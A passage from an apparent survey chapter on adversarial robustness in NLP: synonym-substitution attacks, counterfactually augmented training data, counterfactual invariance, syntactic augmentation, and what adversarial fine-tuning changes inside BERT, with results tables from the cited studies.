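If many synonym attacks change a text's meaning, as "unhealthy" does here, some responses that look like oversensitive errors are reasonable. Training a model to ignore such changes could then cause overinvariant errors. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two common attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 is "agree" and 5 is "strongly agree". The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for a genetic search. The researchers then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people on average agreed that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI, and from between 85% and 95% to below 15% on four other datasets.

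*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS, an attack based on WordNet, had made in news articles. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the word's sense in its sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym for another of its senses. For example, "urge" can be a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it".

Automatic checks miss many word swaps that change a sentence's meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms and measured how similar the new sentences were to the originals, using the sentence encoder that many attacks use as a filter. The similarity was about as high as with true synonyms, so this kind of filter can't distinguish an antonym swap, such as "late" for "early", from a synonym swap. Comparing the counter-fitted embeddings of the individual words separated antonyms from correct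 synonyms almost perfectly, but was much less reliable at separating correct synonyms from synonyms for the wrong sense of the word.

A change of meaning doesn't always change the label. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" in a news article is unlikely to change whether it is about business or sport, so a topic classifier should usually give the same answer. But inference depends on finer distinctions. Chen and colleagues show an MNLI attack that turns "have continued to operate" into "have incessant to operate", which is ungrammatical and hard to label. They also cite earlier human evaluations in which synonym attacks mostly kept the meaning and label. Morris and colleagues argue that such evaluations often asked only how similar two texts were, and that people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

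The objection weakens the synonym side of the trade-off more than the antonym side. Part of SAFER's 26-point improvement for BERT on MNLI may come from the model keeping its answer after swaps that should have changed it. The higher antonym rate does not depend on whether the synonym swaps are valid at test time. Invalid swaps in training would help explain it, because they teach the model to keep a label that may no longer be right.

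The substitution lists might also explain why SAFER and A2T behave differently. Chen and colleagues describe SAFER's lists as near neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings learned from the contexts in which words occur. If the lists came from the ordinary version of GloVe, they probably include some antonyms. A2T's original version uses counter-fitted embeddings, and Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted version of GloVe. But the two methods also differ in how they search and how much of a text they change, so only testing the same method with different lists would show whether the lists are responsible.

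### Training on changes that keep or alter the meaning

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two copies of a film-review dataset, one with 7,382 added examples from TextFooler, the looser attack, and the other with 825 from their stricter attack. They used five random seeds for each. The TextFooler examples slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews and the stricter ones slightly raised it, but neither significantly improved robustness. The difference in accuracy might come from the number of added examples rather than their quality.

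In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) made a more closely matched comparison in machine translation. They trained LSTM models to translate French, German and Czech into English, changing three words in each source sentence to raise the loss while keeping the reference translation the same. In one condition, the attack could replace a word with any other word. This could turn the French for "why do this?" into roughly "building do this?", making the original translation incorrect. In the other, the attack could only misspell words, mostly by swapping letters inside them, so a reader could still recover the meaning.

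The table shows results for training on altered sentences alone. Translation quality is measured by chrF, a score out of 100 for how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of the reference translation. The last column gives the percentage by which a misspelling attack reduced that score, so lower is better. Each cell lists the values for Czech, German and French, in that order.

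| Training | Quality on ordinary text | Loss under misspelling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2 / 49.3 / 55.7 | 24.1 / 24.9 / 23.6 |
| Any replacement | 41.4 / 46.2 / 53.4 | 26.0 / 26.2 / 25.7 |
| Misspellings only | 43.7 / 48.9 / 55.6 | 16.5 / 17.2 / 15.7 |

Unrestricted replacement reduced ordinary quality by two to three points in every language and made the models slightly more vulnerable to misspellings. Training on misspellings barely reduced quality and cut the damage from the attack by about a third. When Michel and colleagues gave the original and altered sentences equal weight, the loss of quality almost disappeared, but models trained on the wrong pairs from unrestricted replacement were still more vulnerable to misspellings than the standard models.

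The comparison holds the architecture, data and number of changes fixed, but the two conditions differ in more than meaning. The misspelled words were outside the models' vocabulary, so each one became the same "unknown word" token, and the network in effect learned to translate with words missing. The robustness test used the same kind of misspelling, which favours models trained on it. A third attack, which replaced words with their nearest neighbours in the embedding space, would have matched synonym training more closely, but Michel and colleagues used it only to test models. They also did not measure overinvariant errors, such as a translation that stays the same after someone negates the source sentence.

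## Training on counterfactual and syntactic examples

Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on each edited text with its new label, whereas Balanced Adversarial Training does not use the correct labels of texts edited with antonyms. Syntactic augmentation changes sentence structure by rule, for example by swapping the subject and object. Models trained on such data usually handle the edited features better, but experimental results are mixed on whether the benefit extends to other features of language.

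### One edited pair in a bag-of-words classifier

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in a review. If the sum is $s$, the classifier predicts "positive" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. A training step of size 1 raises the weight of each word in the review by $1-p$ if the review is positive and lowers it by $p$ if the review is negative.

Suppose all the weights start at zero, and the only training example is the negative review "this horror film is bad". Then $p=0.5$, and one step lowers all five weights to $-0.5$, so "horror" gets the same weight as "bad". If the training data also includes the edited review "this horror film is good", labelled positive, one step on both reviews from zero weights lowers the weight of "bad" to $-0.5$ and raises the weight of "good" to $0.5$. The other four words occur in both reviews, so the changes to their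 weights cancel, and these weights stay at zero however long training continues.

The pair is less effective at correcting a preference the classifier already has. If earlier training gave "horror" a weight of $-1$, training on the pair moves the total of the four shared weights back towards zero, partly by raising the weights of "this", "film" and "is". Correcting the weight of "horror" itself takes many pairs that combine it with different words.

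Words that an edit leaves unchanged cannot decide the label by themselves, but they may still matter in combination with others. Editing "this film is not good" to "this film is not bad" changes the label from negative to positive but keeps "not". A bag-of-words classifier would learn from this pair that "bad" is a positive word. A model that can represent combinations of words could learn that "not" reverses the sentiment of the word after it, though this pair doesn't guarantee that it will.

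### Human edits to film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The workers edited 2,440 IMDb reviews, spending about five minutes on each, and 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews were used for training. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so there were many ways to reverse the label.

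A linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave "horror" a strongly negative weight and "romantic" a strongly positive one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so each also appeared in edited reviews with the opposite label, and neither word predicted sentiment in the combined data.

The table compares 3,400 original reviews with 3,400 reviews in original and edited pairs. It gives accuracy in percent for BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that here uses word counts.

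| Test set | SVM, originals → pairs | BERT, originals → pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 85.1 → 83.7 | 90.2 → 88.5 |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 54.3 → 87.3 | 86.1 → 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 → 77.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 → 66.5 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 → 87.6 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews arose partly because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the edits have a recognisable style. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, since no one edited those texts. Training on pairs gave higher accuracy there in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model, but lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews by one or two points for the two models in the table.

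Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed a linear model of why training on counterfactually edited examples works. A hidden common cause $z$ affects two features, $x_1=z+u_1$ and $x_2=z+u_2$, but the label depends only on the first, as $y=x_1+u_y$. For example, $x_1$ could be the opinions in a review and $x_2$ its genre. A regression gives $x_2$ no weight if $x_1$ is measured exactly, but some weight if the measurement is noisy, because genre then carries some information about the opinions that the noise hides. If $z$, the $u$ terms and the measurement noise all have variance 1, the best weights are 0.6 for the noisy $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of opinions has a similar effect to measurement noise. Editing sets $x_1$ independently of $z$,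 which removes the correlation between genre and label, so the weight on $x_2$ returns to zero even with the noise.

They tested the analogy by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that workers had edited lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, as expected if the unedited words carried signals specific to film reviews. The pattern was weaker for BERT. Replacing the edited words lowered its accuracy by 18 points on IMDb and 31 on Yelp, and replacing the unedited words lowered it by 16 and 14.

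### Counterfactual invariance

A complementary approach specifies what a model should ignore and requires its predictions not to depend on it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let $Z$ be an aspect of a text that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$ and all else stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

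$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

except on a set of cases with probability zero. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical patterns that every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

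In film reviews, a writer's opinion $Y$ shapes the text $X$, so an invariant predictor must satisfy $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$, meaning that its predictions are independent of genre $Z$ among reviews with the same label. Suppose that 80% of romance reviews and 20% of horror reviews are positive, with equal numbers of each. A perfect sentiment classifier reproduces these rates, so its predictions depend on genre overall. A classifier required to predict positive sentiment at the same rate for both genres would mislabel at least 30% of the reviews.

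A product review is written before readers vote on whether it is helpful, and its text affects that label. Let $Z$ be the review's sentiment, which should not affect the prediction, and suppose that people who buy books both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. The type of product then links sentiment and votes. If this is the only non-causal link between them, an invariant predictor must satisfy $f(X)\perp Z$, without conditioning on the label. Looking only at reviews voted helpful would create a new dependence between sentiment and the usefulness of the text. Among these reviews, a positive one is more likely to be of a book, and book buyers' generosity partly explains its votes, so its text need not be as useful.

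The required independence also depends on how the data were selected. It is again conditional on $Y$ if the text affects the label, sentiment adds nothing useful, and $Z$ and $Y$ are linked only because some combinations of them were more likely to enter the dataset.

Veitch and colleagues turn each pattern into a penalty on differences in the distribution of predictions across values of $Z$. In one test, they fine-tuned BERT to predict ratings from clothing reviews after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. Reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, which suits these data, and as few as 2.8% with the unconditional penalty. Strong versions of the unconditional penalty also reduced accuracy. On a task where the label shapes the text, the unconditional penalty made BERT more sensitive to sentiment, as tested by swapping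 positive and negative adjectives in real reviews.

A classifier can meet either condition without being invariant. Its answers on individual reviews could change with the genre, as long as the changes cancel out within each group. Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because the enthusiasm caused the detail, a predictor invariant to sentiment must ignore the detail, even though detail predicts helpfulness everywhere.

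Counterfactual augmentation removes the need to choose between the two penalties in the film-review case. If every review has an edited version with the opposite label and the same genre, each genre in the combined data has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Genre and label are then independent, so any predictor that meets the conditional requirement also meets the unconditional one.

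### Subject–object inversion

In natural language inference, word overlap can be a shortcut, much like genre. When every word of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also occurs in the first, the label is usually "entailment". BERT fine-tuned on MNLI tends to predict that "the lawyer saw the actor" entails "the actor saw the lawyer". HANS, a set of template sentences, tests for this error with pairs that have complete word overlap but are not entailments.

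Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's reliance on these heuristics. Pre-training may not have given BERT the syntactic information it needs, in which case it should need many examples of each construction. Alternatively, BERT may have the information but have been trained on too few MNLI examples that require it, in which case a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

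Their most effective method took an MNLI sentence, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", paired it with its inversion, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair as non-entailment. On HANS pairs with complete overlap and no entailment, average accuracy rose from 0.28 without augmentation to 0.46 with 101 added examples, 0.71 with 405 and 0.73 with 1,215. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84 throughout. Each augmented figure averages 15 training runs, and the baseline averages 100.

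BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0.19 to 1.00 with 405 or more added examples. The table shows accuracy on other constructions before and after adding 1,215 examples.

| Construction | Correct answer: not entailed | Correct answer: entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 0.41 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
| Relative clause | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
| Conjunction | 0.45 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
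| Passive | 0.01 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.67 |

BERT improved on constructions beyond the one it was trained on, which is the main evidence that it drew on syntactic knowledge it already had. For example, it became much better at rejecting the inference from "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" to "The banker called the tourists". No added example contained that construction, and "banker" and "tourists" appear in the same order in both sentences, so a rule that rejects any reversal of two nouns would not help. The small number of added examples supports the same conclusion, since 405 is only about 0.1% of the MNLI training set. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no reliable improvement, so the benefit came from the syntactic change rather than from unusual word orders.

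But part of the gain came from BERT predicting entailment less often. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell for every construction in the table. For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, this loss was much smaller than the gain on non-entailed pairs, so BERT got better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. For passives, the loss was larger than the gain.

The passive results suggest that BERT also learned a superficial rule about word order, treating any swap of the two nouns as a sign of non-entailment. A model using this rule would wrongly deny that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and accuracy on these pairs fell from 1.00 to 0.67. It would also fail to see that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", because the nouns stay in the same order. Accuracy on those pairs reached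 only 0.13. Min and colleagues suggest instead that BERT's pre-training may represent passives poorly, and that it would need many more examples of them. Training on 1,215 passive examples did not help, as accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 0.01.

Inversion also did little to correct some other shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any unbroken sequence of words within it. Under this assumption, "The managers near the scientist shouted" would entail "The scientist shouted". On non-entailed pairs of this general kind, accuracy rose only from 0.05 to 0.23.

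### No advantage on natural language inference

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also collected edits for SNLI. Workers changed either sentence of a pair to produce each of the two other labels, giving 6,664 edited training pairs from about 1,670 originals. Because workers could change the first sentence and leave the second alone, the same second sentence could appear with all three labels. This weakened a known shortcut, predicting the label from the second sentence alone. An LSTM that saw only the second sentence scored 60% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always guessing the most common label scores 35%.

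Removing this shortcut did not improve performance on new kinds of text any more than adding ordinary data did. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They did 20 training runs for each set and tested the models on MNLI, which covers a wider range of texts than SNLI's image captions. Adding the edits to the originals improved accuracy, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well.

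Diversity may explain the result. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary samples and 21,500 in the originals. An edited example mostly repeats text already in the dataset, so it adds less variety than a new one. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one. If so, each edited example would have to be more useful than a new one to justify collecting it.

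The model trained on edits did worse than both of the others when Huang and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged. The researchers suspected that the edits had strengthened an association, already common in SNLI, between words such as "not" and contradiction.

The comparison on film reviews also controlled for the number of examples, so dataset size does not explain why the edits helped there but not on SNLI. The difference may be due to text length. A worker usually has to change several expressions of opinion to reverse the sentiment of a long review, while changing one or two words is often enough to change the label of an SNLI pair. Each edited review may therefore cover more of the language that matters for the task.

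### What the edits leave out

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) proposed a more general explanation based on coverage. They call a feature robust if its relation to the label stays the same in new data, and spurious if it may change. Editing a robust feature strengthens its link to the label. But any feature that workers leave unedited, whether spurious or robust, then appears equally often with each label, so a model may learn to ignore it.

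A small example in their framework shows the drawback. Suppose three features, two robust and one spurious, each equal the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus independent noise of variance 1. The table gives the least-squares weights for each kind of training data, and the accuracy when the spurious feature becomes pure noise or reverses its relation to the label.

| Training data | Weights (robust, robust, spurious) | Spurious feature is noise | Spurious feature reverses |
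|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 88% | 72% |
| Edits to one robust feature | (0.5, 0, 0) | 84% | 84% |
| Edits to both robust features | (0.33, 0.33, 0) | 92% | 92% |

Editing only one of the two robust features does worse than no editing if the spurious feature stops being informative in the new data, but better if it becomes misleading. Editing both is best in either case. Joshi and He prove that, in their setting, training on incomplete edits can produce higher error than training without augmentation when the edited features carry too little of the signal.

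To test this on text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type. A lexical edit replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, an insertion only adds words, and a phrase edit replaces a short phrase. They fine-tuned RoBERTa either on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, or on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs, with a column for each type of edit in the test pairs.

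| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on lexical edits or insertions gained four or five points on the type of edit they were trained on and usually lost accuracy on other types. Accuracy on negation was 14 points lower after training on insertions than after training on ordinary pairs. Training on phrase edits did little harm, probably because they include many kinds of change.

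The losses were much smaller on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Models trained with lexical edits did better than the baseline on all five types of edit in the test, by 2 to 12 points. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on two other types, but by less than three points. One likely reason is that edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 examples in each BoolQ training set, compared with half the data on SNLI. The remaining BoolQ examples still linked the unedited features to the label.

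When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. With a mixture of edits, augmentation helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, ordinary SNLI pairs worked better, presumably because new pairs kept adding variety while new edits repeated the same kinds of change. The effect of the edits also depended on pre-training. Training on the edited dataset rather than ordinary SNLI pairs lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 73.8% to 70.0%, but changed BERT's only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs.

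They confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Workers often produced contradictions by inserting "not" or "no", so negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited dataset than in the originals. Models trained on the edited dataset scored 55.7% on MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, while models trained on ordinary pairs scored 63.3%. The edits also strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on HANS pairs that are not entailments. The workers' edits evidently did not provide the information about word order that Min and colleagues' inversions did, though Min and colleagues added theirs to a much larger training set.

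### Accuracy on new data and adversarial robustness

Better accuracy on new kinds of text doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to attacks. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured both for several ways of modifying training data. For natural language inference, they compared RoBERTa trained on SNLI alone with four alternatives: adding MNLI, adding randomly altered copies of SNLI examples, using a debiasing method that discounts known shortcuts, and removing the 90% of SNLI examples that were easiest for simple classifiers. The altered copies keep their original labels, so this is not counterfactual augmentation.

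The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary SNLI pairs, on three challenge sets (including HANS), and on SNLI pairs after label-preserving changes such as misspellings and synonyms. The last two columns are averages.

| Training method | SNLI | Challenge sets | Altered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| With MNLI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| With altered copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
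| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

Filtering gave the highest accuracy on the challenge sets and by far the lowest on altered pairs. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering harms robustness, but the figures do not show that the filtered model was more sensitive to the alterations. That model was already inaccurate on ordinary pairs and did slightly better on the altered ones. Filtering reduced its general accuracy on SNLI, which also lowers any robustness score that counts correct answers.

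The other three methods raised accuracy on the challenge sets by less than two points and on altered pairs by less than half a point. Gokhale and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so the robustness gains may be due to chance. In question answering, adding five more datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of text by almost 10 points but on altered questions by only 1.4. Filtering lowered both by more than 11 points. These results support their advice to measure both properties, since one can improve a lot while the other barely changes. But their alterations mostly test for oversensitive errors, so the experiments do not show whether any method made models better at noticing changes in meaning.

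### Edits written by models

Language models can write edits more cheaply than crowd workers, which weakens the cost objection. But a model may also favour a few kinds of edit, so the coverage problem could remain. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four automatic methods, published between 2017 and 2020, for reversing the sentiment of a review. BERT trained on the resulting pairs scored between 62% and 78% on Amazon reviews, compared with 83% for human edits and 80% for original reviews alone. On Twitter posts, three of the four methods did about as well as original reviews alone or better, but human edits still did best.

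Later methods let the model change more of the text. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce changes that are too simple. Their method generates reviews that have the opposite sentiment and still resemble the originals, without keeping the edits minimal. In some settings, training on these reviews improved sentiment classification more than training on human edits. Larger edits add variety but weaken the logic of the minimal pair, because each additional change is another possible reason for the new label.

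Other work automates the choice of what to edit. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) describes a method for lowering the mutual information between spurious signals and the label. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent, as genre and sentiment are in a fully paired dataset. The method works with models that first select a rationale, the words they base their prediction on. Augmentation helped most when the original selector made many errors, and the paper suggested repeating the process with each improved selector. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) develops such a repeated procedure and measures how precisely the selected words match the relevant ones, on both real text and text generated by large language models.

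Researchers can also change how a model learns from the pairs. *PairCFR* (2024) adds contrastive learning to training on the human-edited IMDb and SNLI data. Joshi and He suggest penalising a model for relying too heavily on the edited features. To increase coverage, they propose masking different parts of a text, having a language model fill the gaps, and asking people to label the results. Because people label each text after it is edited, the dataset can include changes that preserve the label as well as changes that reverse it.

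## What changes inside adversarially trained models

Two models can make the same predictions through different computations, so testing their predictions doesn't show how adversarial training changed those computations. Researchers have looked for such changes in BERT, smaller text classifiers, GPT-2 and a chat model. Their findings are hard to combine because the studies use different perturbation sets and different measures of what happens inside the network.

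### Probes, attributions and singular values

A probe is a trained classifier, and a powerful one may learn a property from its own training data instead of finding it in the hidden activations. Researchers therefore use simple probes or compare probes of several sizes. Another kind of test, which needs no training, masks one word of a sentence and checks whether the model's word-prediction layer scores a grammatical candidate above an ungrammatical one.

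A model can encode a feature without using it. Suppose a sentence has the hidden vector $(1,-1)$, where the first number records sentiment and the second records tense, and the classifier's score is $2h_1+0h_2$. A probe can recover the tense perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ never changes the label. To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

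Attribution methods score each word by its contribution to one prediction. Integrated gradients moves the input $x$ in a straight line from a neutral baseline $x^0$, such as a vector of zeros, and adds up the effect of each coordinate along the way:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x^0+t(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

LIME makes many altered copies of the text, fits a linear model to the predictions on them, and uses that linear model's weights as word scores. Attributions bear more directly than probes on what the model uses, but they reduce a nonlinear computation to one number per word, and two attribution methods can disagree.

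Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into components ordered by size, $H=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Here, each row of $H$ is the hidden vector of one word in a sentence. If all the rows are identical, one component reproduces the whole matrix, and the more independently the rows vary, the more components it takes. The share of variance that the first $r$ components explain is the sum of their $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum over all components. A component with a large share may affect the output no more than tense did in the example.

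### BERT's grammar after adversarial fine-tuning

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without adversarial training on four classification datasets. DBpedia sorts encyclopedia entries by type, SUBJ separates subjective from objective sentences, AGNews sorts news by topic, and MR contains positive and negative film reviews. The attack perturbed each text's embeddings over 20 steps, with a single limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation to the whole text. They avoided tasks with pairs of sentences because attention between the two would be harder to interpret.

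They first measured how far each model had moved from BERT. They masked one word at a time and added the Kullback–Leibler divergences, in both directions, between the two models' probabilities for the missing word. The distance grew during training, but it grew less under 20-step adversarial training than under standard training on all four datasets, even though nothing in the adversarial objective rewards staying close to BERT. Models trained with a single-step version also stayed closer than those given standard training, except on DBpedia.

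The table gives percentages for standard → adversarial training. Anaphora agreement tests whether a word such as "himself" matches the noun it refers to. The two sets of test sentences come from Marvin and Linzen (2018) and Warstadt and colleagues (2020). The parsing row shows how often a linear probe on the last layer attached a word to its correct parent in the sentence's grammatical tree.

| Test | BERT itself | DBpedia | SUBJ | AGNews | MR |
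|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, normal order | – | 99.4 → 99.3 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 94.3 → 93.7 | 87.1 → 86.9 |
| Classification, shuffled words | – | 94.6 → 94.0 | 81.2 → 72.6 | 90.2 → 88.6 | 71.3 → 68.6 |
| Anaphora, Marvin and Linzen | 95.3 | 95.1 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 89.4 | 65.0 → 90.7 | 69.5 → 90.0 |
| Anaphora, Warstadt and colleagues | 97.2 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 98.1 | 89.9 → 95.5 |
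| Parsing | 79.3 | 74.9 → 76.4 | 72.7 → 74.8 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 66.6 → 74.2 |

Adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than standard models when the words were shuffled, most clearly on SUBJ, so their decisions depended more on word order. They didn't necessarily use word order correctly, since a model could also fail on shuffled text because the text looks unnatural. On shuffled MR reviews, accuracy was slightly higher after single-step adversarial training (71.9%) than after standard training.

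Adversarially trained models scored higher on grammar than models with standard fine-tuning in 26 of 32 comparisons across eight tests and four datasets. They did better in every comparison that used parsing probes. Larger probes with a nonlinear layer gave the same ordering, with BERT before fine-tuning ahead of both kinds of fine-tuned model. The difference was greatest near the output. For MR, the parsing gap was 7.6 percentage points at the last layer, while the gaps at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers were closer to one point. Standard fine-tuning seems to discard grammatical information mainly in the layers it adapts most to the task, and adversarial training reduces how much is lost.

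DBpedia is the main exception. The standard and adversarial models each scored higher on four of the eight grammar tests, and adversarial training lowered scores for anaphora agreement on Marvin and Linzen's sentences. This is likely because standard fine-tuning on DBpedia had barely lowered BERT's scores on most of these tests, leaving little damage for adversarial training to prevent. Preserving BERT's original abilities can't explain every gain on the other datasets. On island effects, which are limits on what part of a sentence a question can ask about, BERT scored 76.4%, but the AGNews model scored 78.8% after standard training and 85.6% after adversarial training.

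The gains on Marvin and Linzen's sentences are probably inflated. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the attack radius from four values using a test based on those sentences, so they selected the adversarial models partly for their grammar, while standard training had no such setting to tune. On AGNews, anaphora agreement improved by almost 26 points on the sentences used for tuning but only 3 on the others. The two sets contain different constructions, which may explain part of that difference. The experiment still shows that some attack radius preserves grammar, but it does not show that a radius chosen for accuracy or robustness would do so.

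The agreement tests also call for caution because they read the activations through BERT's original word-prediction layer. Classification training does not train that layer to match changes in the layers below, so a low score may mean that the old output layer no longer fits the new activations, even if the grammatical information is still there. The parsing probes avoid this problem because the researchers trained them afresh on each model. Their gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 points are therefore a better estimate of what standard fine-tuning loses.

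Each model also comes from a single fine-tuning run. The researchers averaged its ten best checkpoints, which does not measure variation between runs. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they did not include a control with random noise of the same size, and they expect other regularization methods to bring similar benefits. The worst-case search may therefore matter less than restraining fine-tuning in general.

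Min and colleagues found that a few hundred inverted sentences were enough to make BERT use syntax it already had. The adversarial results also fit the view that fine-tuning, more than pre-training, causes BERT's syntactic failures. But the adversarial experiments didn't use sentence pairs, so they don't show whether the better-preserved grammar would help a model recognize that "the lawyer saw the actor" doesn't imply "the actor saw the lawyer".

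### Influential words and the whole-sentence budget

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that standard fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the representation of the whole sentence. To test this, they replaced the activations at one layer with their largest one or two SVD components and ran the remaining layers as usual. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than the standard ones, especially when the replacement was in a middle layer. The researchers take this to mean that these models' representations are richer. At the least, the models' decisions depended on more than the one or two largest components, which a probe alone could not show.

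They also measured the influence of word $j$ on word $i$ at layer $l$ by how fast the length of the hidden vector $h_i^l$ changes with the embedding $x_j$:

$$S_{ij}^l=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\lVert h_i^l\rVert}{\partial x_j}\right\rVert.$$

The researchers built a tree for each sentence from these scores, with the most influential word at the root. After adversarial training, the trees were deeper and each word had fewer branches. In three example review sentences, the trees from standard training had "tentative", "stunning" or "price" at the root and every other word attached directly to it, while the trees from adversarial training had two or three levels. Because the trees come from gradients, uneven influence among words can produce a flat tree even if the model has lost no grammatical knowledge.

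In the linear case, a Euclidean budget for the whole sentence favours spreading weight over many words. The attack puts a similar pressure on a network. For small perturbations, it shifts each word in proportion to the length of the gradient there, so the most influential word shifts the most. Suppose the gradient has length 3 at one word and 1 at each of four others. The attack then raises the loss by $\epsilon\sqrt{3^2+4}\approx3.6\epsilon$. If the same total were spread evenly, at 1.4 per word, the loss would rise by about $3.1\epsilon$. With a separate budget for each word, the loss would rise by $7\epsilon$ in both cases, so the attack would create no pressure towards either.

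The BERT result is therefore in the predicted direction, but the match is loose. The calculation concerns each word's effect on the loss, whereas the trees show its effect on the vectors of other words. It also has no bearing on grammar, since a classifier that spread its weight evenly over a bag of words would ignore word order. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution with or without a Euclidean attacker, so any lasting difference in BERT must come from its nonlinear layers, its optimizer or the limited number of training steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a separate perturbation budget for each word, which would test whether the shape of the perturbation set matters.

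### Distance from the pre-trained weights

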